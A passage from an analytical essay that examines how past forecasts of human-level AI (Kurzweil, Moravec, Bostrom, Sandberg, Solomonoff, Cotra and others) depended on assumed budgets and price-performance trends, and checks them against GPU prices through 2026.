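The model is harder to reconcile with that curve. In the model, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending, N. In the fitted curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. If both are right, world spending on computing rose only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, or about 1.2% a year, but it actually rose from the cost of some census machines and office calculators to more than $100 billion a year. The mismatch continues after 2000. Kurzweil expected spending to increase about tenfold between 2005 and 2030, which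 in his model would make price-performance grow ten times as fast, doubling every five weeks instead of every year.

Kurzweil could have fixed the model by assuming diminishing returns, so that a tenfold increase in the world's computing power would raise the yearly growth of knowledge much less than tenfold. But he thought the model was already cautious, because it made computing power rise in proportion to knowledge, even though separate inventions tend to multiply each other's effects. In the appendix, he tried some stronger feedbacks and found that knowledge became infinite at a definite date. He rejected that result because matter and energy appear to be finite.

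He also derived a double exponential there without any spending. If knowledge has a network effect, so that each piece is worth more when there are more pieces to connect it to, its growth gets an additional term, W · ln W, which is enough to make the growth rate increase exponentially. So N was one possible explanation of a curve that Kurzweil already had, and removing it from the model would not have changed any of the dates.

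If price-performance had kept doubling about every 14 months, its rate on the curve in 2000, $1,000 would have bought 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2027 or 2028 instead of late 2023. Even if growing expenditure caused all of the acceleration, it brought the date forward by only about four years. The acceleration makes more difference to later dates. On the curve, $1,000 buys as much computing as ten billion brains by 2049, whereas steady growth at the 2000 rate would have taken until the late 2060s.

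A project that raises its own budget gets more computing power at once, at today's prices, whereas in Kurzweil's model higher spending improves computers only by gradually adding to engineers' knowledge of how to build better ones for everybody. He described V as the power of each "(constant cost)" device, and N as the resources the world puts into such devices. Total spending on computing can therefore keep growing while the cost of each machine in the forecast stays the same.

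### World spending and the year 2045

Kurzweil did use a growing sum of money directly in one forecast, which put the Singularity in 2045. By then, he expected technology to improve so fast that people without enhanced brains couldn't follow it. This is a much bigger event than human-level AI, which he expected by 2029.

AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation from the book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. (Kurzweil was being careful here, because in the questions and answers he had $1,000 buying a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹, by 2030.) The world was spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computing in 2005, and he thought that a rise to $10¹² by 2030 was a conservative assumption. A trillion dollars contains a billion sums of $1,000, so the computers made in one year would perform at least

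10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.

Ten billion people with 10¹⁶ each also make 10²⁶. By the early 2030s, then, the computer industry would be adding the equivalent of all human brains every year. Kurzweil didn't think this was a deep enough change to count as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, however, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, and a year's production would be

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second,

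a billion times the capacity of the human race. The billion in this forecast is just the number of $1,000 computers that a trillion dollars can buy.

AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion, or why the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. It also objected that Kurzweil should have compared existing brains with all the computers in operation, not just those produced in a single year. The difference matters little if hardware lasts only a few years. When production doubles annually, all the machines ever made have about twice the power of the latest year's output, so the correction changes the date by roughly a year.

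The price trend has a larger discrepancy. To get from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, price-performance has to double every five or six months. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, it doubles every eight to ten months in that period and reaches 10²⁶ in 2049, the date he gives in the appendix. In 2008 he gave 2055 for much the same milestone.

Spending growth plays a small part in Kurzweil's forecast. Spending grows tenfold over 25 years, while price-performance grows a billionfold in about half that time. If world spending had stayed at $10¹¹ a year, production would have reached 10³⁵ only about two years later on the fitted curve. Kurzweil also gave two different figures for spending in 2005. His appendix put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year, ten times the figure in his main argument, but this difference hardly matters for the same reason.

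The total also doesn't show how much any one project can spend. Suppose that the world spends $10¹² on computers in a year when $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. It could buy a billion machines at $1,000 each, each with the capacity of ten brains, or a thousand machines at $1 billion each, each with the capacity of ten million brains. Kurzweil's argument for 2045 is the same in both cases because it uses only the total. But the two cases have very different implications for the date of the first human-level machine. Even in 2005, 1% of the lower figure for world spending would have been $1 billion, a million times his yardstick.

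Kurzweil had some reason not to worry about this, because he didn't expect the software until 2029. By then, supercomputers would have had enough power to match a brain for almost twenty years, and even a $1,000 personal computer would have the power of a thousand brains.

This defense assumes that software progress doesn't depend on how much computing researchers can afford. Kurzweil had seen a case where it might. He wrote in 2001 that his team had spent years teaching a research computer to recognize speech, playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its mistakes, after which anyone could load the trained patterns onto a personal computer in seconds. The teaching is a one-time cost, like the learning in Moravec's robot factory. Kurzweil gave the example to show how easily machines share what they have learned. He did not estimate how much computing it would take to teach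 a machine everything a person knows, or what that would cost.

### The 2024 book

Kurzweil returned to these forecasts in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), when developers were already training neural networks such as GPT-4 on enormous collections of examples. He kept both of his main dates, 2029 and 2045, and kept price-performance at the center of the argument. His first graph shows how much computing power a dollar could buy from 1939 to 2023, adjusted for inflation, and he introduces it as the most important trend behind modern technology. When an interviewer in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* asked what had led him to those dates, he pointed to the same graph.

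The unit on the graph is now one dollar instead of $1,000, and the growth rate is lower than before. Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and that price-performance doubles about every 16 months. In 2005 he had said about every year, and on his fitted curve the doubling time should have fallen to 11 months by 2023. (His data for that year are about two orders of magnitude below the forecast, according to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*.)

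Kurzweil also attributes the success of neural networks to falling prices. Researchers had known since the 1960s that networks with many layers might be powerful, but he says it became cheap enough to assemble the computing power and examples to train them only in the mid-2010s. He calculates that price-performance improved by a factor of 2.8 billion between 1969, when a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert turned funders against neural networks, and 2016. Falling prices are surely a large part of the explanation, but a developer can also train a larger network by spending more, and a chart of computing per dollar can't show whether anybody did.

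He does report rising investment in AI. Companies around the world invested $189 billion in it in 2022, thirteen times as much as ten years earlier, which is a doubling every 2.7 years. Like the trillion dollars in the argument for 2045, this is a worldwide total, so the budget for training one system could have grown much faster or much more slowly.

One of his comparisons suggests that budgets grew. In 1959, he writes, the PDP-1 computer performed about 100,000 operations per second, and by 2023 a machine that customers could rent from Google performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁹. Speed therefore increased 260 trillion times, while the computing that a dollar could buy increased only 1.6 trillion times. If both machines were close to the best value of their day, the newer one cost about 160 times as much, adjusted for inflation.

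## How far the choice of budget moves the predicted date

At the same price-performance, a machine that costs 160 times as much does 160 times as much computing. If price-performance doubles every 16 months, the rate Kurzweil gives in his 2024 book, a buyer with a fixed budget would have to wait almost ten years for the same gain. We can convert any change of budget into years this way to work out how far the choice of $1,000 moved the forecasts.

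### The crossing date

Let R be the computing that a human-level system requires. In the year of the forecast, a dollar buys p operations per second and the budget is B dollars, so the affordable computing is p × B. If price-performance doubles every d years and the budget doubles every b years, then after t years

affordable computing = pB × 2^(t/d) × 2^(t/b) = pB × 2^(t × (1/d + 1/b)).

The crossing date is the moment when this equals R. Taking logarithms to base 2, which count doublings, gives the wait in years:

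T = log₂(R / pB) ÷ (1/d + 1/b).

The logarithm is the number of doublings by which today's affordable machine falls short. The sum in brackets is the number of doublings gained each year, 1/d from cheaper hardware and 1/b from more money. A budget that never grows has an infinitely long doubling time, so 1/b is zero and the formula shrinks to

T = d × log₂(R / pB).

The same equations work for training compute if R is a total number of operations and p is the total number that a dollar buys.

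Some forecasters prefer yearly multiples to doubling times. Astral Codex Ten writes 40% growth in spending as 1.4, which means spending doubles about every two years. Yearly multiples can be multiplied together, so if spending grows 1.4-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.32-fold (doubling every two and a half years), the computing that the budget can buy grows 1.85-fold a year.

Both versions assume steady exponential trends. They also assume that a large machine gives as much useful computing per dollar as a small one, which Moravec's experience with the Connection Machine gave him reason to doubt.

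### A constant budget of the wrong size

If a forecaster holds the budget at B when the right constant figure was B′, the predicted date is wrong by

d × log₂(B′ / B) years.

This is the level error. It depends only on the price trend and the ratio of the budgets, not on R or p, so two forecasters whose estimates of the brain differ a thousandfold still make the same error if they choose the same wrong budget.

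| Budget instead of $1,000 | Doublings | Years earlier if price-performance doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 6.6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| $1 million | 10.0 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| $20 million | 14.3 | 14 | 21 | 29 |
| $1 billion | 19.9 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Moravec reported the three doubling times in the table for different periods after the war. According to AI Impacts, MIPS per dollar has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, and FLOPS per dollar about every 7.7 years. These rates, equivalent to doubling times of 1.5 and 2.3 years, mean that raising the budget from $1,000 to $1 million brings the predicted date forward by 15 or 23 years. The choice of budget matters more when prices fall slowly. At the slowest rates AI Impacts has found, a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, the same increase would bring the date forward by 30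 to 48 years.

Moravec's own dates differ by about as much as those in the table. In 1998 he put the largest supercomputers within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and expected their successors to be powerful enough in a decade, or around 2008. He expected $1,000 machines to get there in the 2020s, which is 12 to 21 years later. For a $20 million supercomputer, the formula gives a gap of 14 years at a doubling time of 12 months and 21 years at 18 months. In *Mind Children*, Moravec put about 20 years between a $10 million supercomputer and a $1,000 personal computer of the same power. That price ratio of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, or one every 18 months, which was his doubling time for the 1980s.

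Moravec also worked through smaller changes in the toy model from his reply to Hanson, in which prices halve every year and ordinary workstations match the brain in year 20. If the funders fire half of the 1,000 researchers and double the computing of the rest, the date moves to year 19. If they fire seven-eighths and give the rest eight times as much, it moves to year 17. Each doubling of the budget per researcher saves one year, as the formula requires, so Moravec's arithmetic was right. He disagreed with his critics about which budget anyone would actually provide.

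The size of the level error is easier to judge from a real purchase. In the mid-1980s Moravec thought that matching the brain would take 10 trillion operations per second. Virginia Tech, a public university, built a computer of that speed in 2003 by linking about 1,100 Apple desktops. According to R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003), the cluster cost $5.2 million, took less than four months to build, and ran at 10.28 trillion FLOP/s, making it the third-fastest computer in the world. The university then replaced the desktops with faster Apple servers for about $600,000 more, which raised the speed to 12.25 trillion FLOP/s, as The Mac Observer's *Virginia Tech Xserve G5 Cluster Hits 12.25 Teraflops* reported.

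Virginia Tech reached the supercomputer power forecast in *Mind Children* about six years early, at half the forecast price. For a $1,000 computer to match the original cluster, price-performance had to improve 5,200-fold, which takes 12.3 doublings. That would happen in 2016 with yearly doubling, in 2022 with doubling every 18 months, and in 2028 with doubling every two years. A university with a few million dollars could therefore have this much computing power 12 to 25 years before a household with $1,000.

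Human-level AI did not arrive in 2003. Moravec pointed out that robotics researchers couldn't use the supercomputers that had reached his original estimate of the required speed. By then, he had also raised that estimate tenfold.

The cluster also cost less than a tenth of the average for comparable systems, so two buyers with the same budget could get very different amounts of computing. A tenfold difference in price-performance equals 3.3 doublings, or three to seven years. If a $20 million machine did only an eighth of the useful work its price suggested, its owner would lose three doublings to inefficiency but would still be 11 doublings ahead of somebody with $1,000.

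### A budget that grows

The growth error comes from treating a growing budget as constant. Cotra's 2020 forecast, for example, used doubling times of 2.5 years for price-performance and, initially, 2 years for spending. Suppose a developer can afford only a thousandth of the computing required, a gap of about ten doublings. If the budget stays constant, closing the gap takes 2.5 × 10 = 25 years. If the budget doubles every 2 years, affordable computing doubles 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 0.9 times a year, and closing the gap takes about 11 years. Leaving out budget growth therefore makes the predicted date about 14 years too late.

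Dividing one wait by the other gives a general rule:

wait with a growing budget = wait with a constant budget × b / (b + d).

With these doubling times, the fraction is 2/4.5, or 44%. Budget growth removes the other 56% of any wait, so assuming a fixed budget causes a larger error in years for more distant forecasts.

| Computing required, as a multiple of what is affordable now | Wait with a constant budget | Wait if the budget doubles every 2 years | Growth error | Growth of the budget in that time |
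|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 years | 11 years | 14 years | 46-fold |
| 1 million | 50 years | 22 years | 28 years | 2,200-fold |
| 1 billion | 75 years | 33 years | 42 years | 100,000-fold |

The level error, by contrast, shifts the predicted date by the same number of years whether the goal is ten years away or fifty, because a larger constant budget is equivalent to a fixed number of doublings in computing power per dollar. A growing budget increases how fast the computing power a buyer can afford grows, so it brings the date forward by more years when the goal is further away.

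The two errors are connected. In the first row of the table, the budget has grown 46-fold by the crossing date, which is 5.5 doublings. A forecaster who had assumed a constant budget 46 times as large would have correctly moved the date forward by 5.5 × 2.5 = 14 years. A fixed budget therefore gives the right date if it equals what somebody will pay on the crossing date, but that sum is harder to guess than today's. If no funder will ever pay more than 1,000 times the present budget, the growth error can't exceed ten doublings of price-performance, or 25 years at Cotra's rate.

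In Moravec's 1998 forecast, assuming the wrong budget level could have shifted the predicted date much more than ignoring budget growth. A supercomputer with 3 million MIPS was about five doublings short of the 100 million MIPS in his forecast. With price-performance doubling every 18 months, a buyer with a constant supercomputer budget would reach that target in between seven and eight years. If the budget also doubled every two years, the buyer would reach it in a little over four. Budget growth therefore brings the date forward by about three years, while raising the budget from $1,000 to $20 million brings it forward by 21.

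Forecasts of training compute are different because the requirement is much further away. The lower end of Cotra's main range was 10³¹ FLOP. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, a tenth of what a dollar's worth of V100 chip could do by running nonstop at full speed for three years. At that price, the training run would have cost about $100 trillion. A developer with $100 million to spend on it in 2020 would have had a millionth of what was needed. With a constant budget, the developer could first afford the run in 2070, but if spending doubled every two years, it could do so in 2042, for about $215 billion.

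Growth in spending also makes the starting budget less important. With a constant budget and Cotra's price trend, each doubling of the starting sum moves the predicted date two and a half years earlier. If spending doubles every two years, each doubling of the starting sum moves the date only 1.1 years, because the developer would soon have reached the larger sum anyway. An initial budget 1,000 times too small then delays the predicted date by 11 years instead of 25.

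Budgets can also shrink, which makes b negative and reverses the sign of the error. They shrank in the decades when AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec also charted in *AI's Sudden Boil*, a slide on his website. His figures for 1965 to 1990 make b about −1.9 years and d about 1.8 years, so the two terms in the formula nearly cancel. A forecaster in 1965 who expected AI laboratories to keep buying $10 million machines would have predicted a nearly 20,000-fold gain by 1990 and been far too early. A forecaster in 1990 who extrapolated the falling budgets would have concluded that AI laboratories might never get brain-equivalent computing. Trends in spending can break more abruptly than trends in price-performance because they depend on the decisions of a few funders.

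### Forecasts that assumed more money

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) based his forecast on the world's fastest supercomputer, which performed 1.5 trillion operations per second at the end of 1997. His lower figure for the brain was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, and he got an upper figure of 10¹⁷ by counting the signals that cross synapses. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or 18 months. The formula gives nearly the same dates. The lower figure requires six doublings from 1.5 trillion, which would take until 2004 or 2007, and the upper one requires 16, which would take until about 2014 or 2022.

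Bostrom's lower figure for the brain is Moravec's own, so most of the difference between 2004–2008 and Moravec's 2020s comes from the budget. The US government had just ordered a $94 million machine for its nuclear weapons program, capable of 3 trillion operations per second. That price is 16.5 doublings above $1,000, equivalent to 17 to 25 years of hardware progress. Bostrom's early date for the hardware was right. In October 2005 he added that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations per second, more than twice the lower figure.

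He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get equally powerful computers, depending on their funding. Ten years is 6.7 doublings at 18 months each or ten doublings at 12 months each, so a laboratory that has to wait that long has between a hundredth and a thousandth of the record machine's price to spend. If that machine costs $94 million, the laboratory has between about $90,000 and $900,000.

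Two years later, Bostrom (2000) cut the delay to "a few years" in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. This time he started from IBM's plan for a machine that would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2005 and assumed a doubling time of two years. The upper figure for the brain was 100 times higher, or 6.6 doublings away, so he expected supercomputers to pass it before 2019. If "a few years" means four, the AI researchers would have a quarter of the record machine's price to spend, far more than he had implied in 1997.

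The speed of the fastest supercomputer is not quite a fixed-budget measure, because each new record holder may cost more than the last. A forecaster who extrapolates the record may therefore include past growth in spending in the doubling time without noticing. Bostrom had used the doubling time for processor speed, so his forecast included little or no spending growth. In a postscript of August 2000, he made the fixed budget explicit, writing that the relevant quantity was how much computing power a sum like $100 million could buy, after inflation. That sum is 100,000 times as large as Moravec's budget. Bostrom expected funding for AI to increase, but mainly after machines had reached human level, when further improvements would become much more valuable.

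In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million project could afford to run a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) lists their dates for three levels of biological detail.

| FLOP/s required | Date for $1 million, extrapolating from supercomputers | Date for $1 million, extrapolating from ordinary computers |
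|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The computing requirement rises by seven powers of ten between the top and bottom rows. That increase takes 25 years on the supercomputer price trend and 45 years on the ordinary computer price trend, so price-performance grows tenfold every 3.6 years on the first and every 6.4 years on the second. A government project with $1 billion could buy a thousand times as much computing, so it would reach each level 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other. A buyer with $1,000 would reach each level later by the same amounts, and could not run even the least detailed simulation until 2030 or 2061. The choice between the two price trends moves the dates more than either change in budget, by 23 to 43 years.

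In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) later replaced the single budget with a range. He generated 100,000 possible futures, each with its own computing requirement, budget and price trend, and found when affordable computing would meet the requirement in each. The budgets ran from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely. The budget stayed constant within each future, though Sandberg suggested refining this part of the model with real data on research funding and its trends. In half of the futures where emulation arrived, it did so before 2064.

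Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of those futures. In the others, the last was either the technology to scan a brain or the neuroscience to interpret the scan, so a somewhat larger computing budget would not have brought emulation forward. A slower simulation also needs less computing power, so running the emulation at a tenth of normal speed would save as much time as having ten times the money.

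Sandberg's model also shows where the simple formula for the level error fails. In his futures, price-performance levels off as it approaches a limit instead of growing exponentially forever. Near the limit, each doubling takes longer than the last, so a given difference in budget moves the crossing by more and more years and can eventually determine whether it happens at all. In about a fifth of his futures, hardware never becomes good enough.

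Grace criticized Moravec's $1,000 budget because she thought somebody would build a human-level AI once it cost around $1 million, if not sooner. She estimated that a machine that lasts three years and replaces a person earning $50 an hour should be worth about that much. She also estimated that computing prices fell tenfold every four years, so a budget 1,000 times as large made the date 12 years earlier. Moravec's chart reached the human level around 2020, which puts the $1 million machine in about 2008.

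Grace's $1 million budget requires the machine to work most hours of the day and night. If it worked only 40 hours a week for three years, it would do about $310,000 worth of work, but at her rate of price decline, lowering the budget to that amount would delay the predicted date by only two years. The same calculation makes $1,000 look extremely low. A $1,000 "brain" that works a 40-hour week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, and Grace pointed out that it could earn at least several hundred times as much.

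An employer comparing a machine with one worker would not pay much more than $1 million, but somebody who wanted the first human-level AI might. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) assumed that large organizations would wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. With a middle estimate of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the brain and a budget of $500,000 an hour, the post put the hardware date at "approximately now". A budget of $100 an hour, which is 5,000 times smaller, would delay that date by 15 to 44 years if the price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the range given in the post.

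The post conceded that no organization seemed willing to pay $500,000 an hour, which is more than $4 billion a year. It also noted that high prices would be more plausible if human-level AI arrived later, because economic growth would have made buyers richer. This supports using a growing budget, but the calculation used a constant one.

### Solomonoff's constant spending

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked when artificial researchers would equal and then far surpass the world's computer scientists, whose combined computing power he put at 10,000 human brains. He guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985, and he assumed that prices would halve every four years. Hardware equal to 10,000 brains would then cost $100 billion in 1985 and, after ten halvings, about $100 million in 2025.

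He didn't explain why he waited for the price to reach $100 million. With a budget of $1 billion, the predicted date would have been 2012. If the budget had started at $100 million in 1985 and doubled every ten years, the date would have been about 2013.

The hardware budget hardly mattered in Solomonoff's forecast for a single machine. By his figures, a government could already have bought one brain's worth of computing for the price of a supercomputer. He thought a general theory of problem solving was still missing, and he expected it to take from 1 to 50 years.

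Once the artificial researchers exist, they help to improve computers, and Solomonoff described this feedback with two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human part equal to 1. Let x be the amount of computing that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let S be yearly spending on artificial researchers (Solomonoff called it R). Then

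dc/dt = S · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c.

The community grows as fast as money can buy machines for it, and price-performance improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that human researchers alone would double price-performance every four years. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²c/dt² = A · c · dc/dt. Integrating this from the starting values gives

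dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + S.

Because of the c² term, the community becomes infinite after a finite time. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold first.

| Yearly spending | S | Years until the community becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.01 | 21.5 |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 11.1 |
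| $100 million | 1 | 4.6 |

Solomonoff used a budget of $10 million a year and got 11 years. Spending differs between rows but stays constant within each, so this is also a fixed-budget forecast, with the budget set per year instead of per machine.

Changing the budget moves the date less here than in the ordinary formula. With a doubling time of four years, a tenfold change in a constant budget would normally shift the date by 13 years. Here, raising spending from $10 million to $100 million a year brings the date forward by six and a half years, and cutting it to $1 million delays the date by about ten years. The artificial researchers make prices fall faster, so each doubling of the budget saves less time.

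The constant budget is hard to believe in this part of the forecast. In the first year, $10 million would buy computing equal to at least a thousand computer scientists, at no more than $10,000 each for hardware that lasts several years. Employers of computer scientists would have good reason to spend far more, and by Solomonoff's equations, ten times the spending would cut the 11 years to less than five.

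## What the $1,000 forecasts got right and what else they left out

The calculations so far have assumed that the forecasters' price trends were correct, but enough time has passed to check them. Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s, and he was right or nearly right, depending on what counts as an operation and what the $1,000 has to cover. Kurzweil expected 10¹⁶ by about 2023, which was 20 to 200 times too high.

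### How much computing $1,000 buys

The cheapest computing comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw the images in video games by doing thousands of similar calculations at once, which is also the kind of calculation neural networks need. In 2017, AI Impacts found that GPUs were much cheaper per operation than ordinary processors, rented computers or supercomputers. On its figures, $1,000 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s from ordinary processors and about 3 × 10¹³ from the best GPUs. Kurzweil was therefore right to expect a large saving from specialized chips, though he had assumed it would be at least 100-fold and it was about 20-fold.

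A GPU's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses this format to compare old chips with new ones. Neural networks usually work well with 16 bits and often with 8. Newer GPUs have circuits that multiply grids of these shorter numbers, and these circuits are several times faster than the ones for 32-bit arithmetic.

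The table divides the top speed that Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, gives for three gaming cards by the price of the card.

| Card and price | 32-bit operations per second for $1,000 | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080, $699 at launch in 2020 | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 4090, $1,599 at launch in 2022 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 5080, $999 at launch in 2025 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
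| RTX 5080, $1,799 in November 2026 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |

At 16-bit precision, $1,000 worth of graphics card passed Moravec's 10¹⁴ in 2020, the first year of his range, but at 32-bit precision it still hadn't by 2026. However, Moravec counted computer instructions, and Grace's conversion puts his figure at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which all four rows of the table reach even at 32 bits.

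Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is out of reach at any of these precisions. In 2023, the best card in the table would have had to be 24 times faster to reach it at 8 bits and 190 times faster at 32 bits. The 8-bit comparison is fairer to him, because he assumed chips built for neural networks. His higher estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, doubles both multiples.

These figures make both forecasts look better than they should in some ways. They are top speeds, which real programs don't reach, and the fast 8-bit and 16-bit circuits can only multiply grids of numbers, whereas Moravec's instructions were general-purpose. The $1,000 also has to cover the rest of the computer, not just the graphics card. The cheapest RTX 5050, Nvidia's entry-level card, cost $420 in the United States in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which would leave $580 for everything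 else. It performs about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per second at 32 bits, 5 × 10¹³ at 16 bits and 10¹⁴ at 8 bits. Counting the whole computer therefore moves Moravec's forecast from comfortably right to borderline and increases Kurzweil's miss to about 100-fold at 8 bits.

Memory is a bigger problem. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, but storing the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take 100,000 gigabytes, or the combined memory of about 6,000 of these cards.

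A fixed budget of $1,000 bought little more than half as much computing in late 2026 as it had at the start of 2025. The RTX 5080 had a list price of $999, but by October 2026 it sold for $2,000 (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). The $1,799 in the table was the lowest price in the week it was reported (Kampman, 2026, *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*). Graphics card prices rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot.

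AI developers mostly buy data-center chips. Epoch AI has tracked the performance per dollar of these chips, averaged over all those sold in each quarter. It measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. A dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. At the later rate, $1,000 buys close to Moravec's number, with roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits or 1.75 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits, again excluding the cost of the server around the chip.

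Epoch AI's figures show computing power per dollar doubling every 1.7 years, after inflation. Kurzweil's curve required a doubling time of 11 months by 2023. Progress had slowed well before then. AI Impacts found a doubling time of 3.7 years between 2011 and 2017 for cheap GPUs on a standard speed test. If the 1.7-year rate continues, $1,000 worth of data-center chips will reach 10¹⁶ operations per second at 8 bits around 2035, twelve years after Kurzweil's date. Letters from Prometheus forecasts even slower progress, with $1,000 most likely buying between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2045. Kurzweil's forecast for that year was 10²⁶.

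### The missing training run

In 2020, $1,000 of graphics hardware reached Moravec's figure, but nobody had human-level AI. Moravec hadn't predicted it by then, as he expected human-level robots only by 2050. But the $1,000 forecasts also counted only the cost of the compute needed to run an AI and left out the cost of training it.

We can get a first idea of that cost from human learning. A person of 30 has been learning for about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, that makes

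10¹⁴ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²³ operations.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten. By Moravec's estimate of the brain, that is about as much computation as a person's brain performs over a whole upbringing and education. GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs, but it was far from able to do the work of a 30-year-old.

According to Astral Codex Ten, training compute for leading models grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a frontier model would have used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 2 × 10²⁶ in 2026, so 10²⁶ is a reasonable round number for those years.

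| Estimate of the brain | Operations in 30 years | Time the brain would need for GPT-3's training compute | Time it would need for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10¹⁴ per second | 10²³ | 30 years | 30,000 years |
| Kurzweil, 10¹⁶ per second | 10²⁵ | 4 months | 300 years |

If either estimate is roughly right, AI systems learn much less from each operation than people do. Counting operations since birth also leaves out how evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Training a human-level system could therefore take far more computation than a brain performs in one lifetime, and Cotra's main estimates began at 10³¹ FLOP.

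A training run of 10²³ operations would not have been expensive. One machine performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 30 years, but 120 of them working together at full speed would need three months. At $1,000 each, they would cost $120,000. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same three months would take 120,000 machines, costing $120 million. So the $1,000 forecasts gave dates that were too early mainly because learning takes so many more operations than the brain performs in a lifetime.

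Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, doesn't think Moravec should have seen this coming. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation with Moravec and later forecasters, he points out that in 1988 a chess programmer wrote a program that searched through possible moves and then ran it. Neural networks with more than a few layers didn't train properly, so there was no obvious way to turn a huge amount of computing into a better program. Even in 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107 models because making one model bigger didn't help much.

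This is a fair defense of the number, but a weaker one of leaving out the price of the computing needed for learning. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that learning took a lot of computing, as Moravec's factory computers and Kurzweil's speech recognizer show.

### Errors that cancel

The forecasts left out training, which made their dates too early, and budget growth, which made them too late. We can compare the two errors by counting doublings of price-performance.

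A $1,000 machine that runs at 10¹⁴ operations per second for three years performs about 10²² operations. Suppose that creating a human-level system takes 10²⁶ operations, which is 10,000 times as many. If price-performance doubles every two years, a forecaster who ignores training is 13.3 doublings, or about 27 years, too early. Suppose also that developers' budgets have grown to $10 million by the time they attempt it. That is 10,000 times $1,000, so ignoring budget growth makes the forecast about 27 years too late, which cancels the first error and leaves the forecaster with the right date.

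Other assumptions give other results.

| Training compute required | Budget when developers train the system | Error from ignoring training | Error from ignoring budget growth | Forecast date is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $10 million | 27 years too early | 27 years too late | Right |
| 10²⁶ | $10 billion | 27 years too early | 47 years too late | 20 years too late |
| 10²⁹ | $10 million | 47 years too early | 27 years too late | 20 years too early |
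| 10²⁹ | $10 billion | 47 years too early | 47 years too late | Right |

Training runs usually last months rather than three years. A developer who wants to finish in three months gets a twelfth as many operations from the same chips, which adds another seven years to the error from ignoring training.

The forecasts had at least two more errors, also in opposite directions. Prices fell more slowly than Kurzweil expected, which made his dates too early. Researchers also found ways to train the same system with less computing, and did so faster than most forecasters assumed, which made dates too late.

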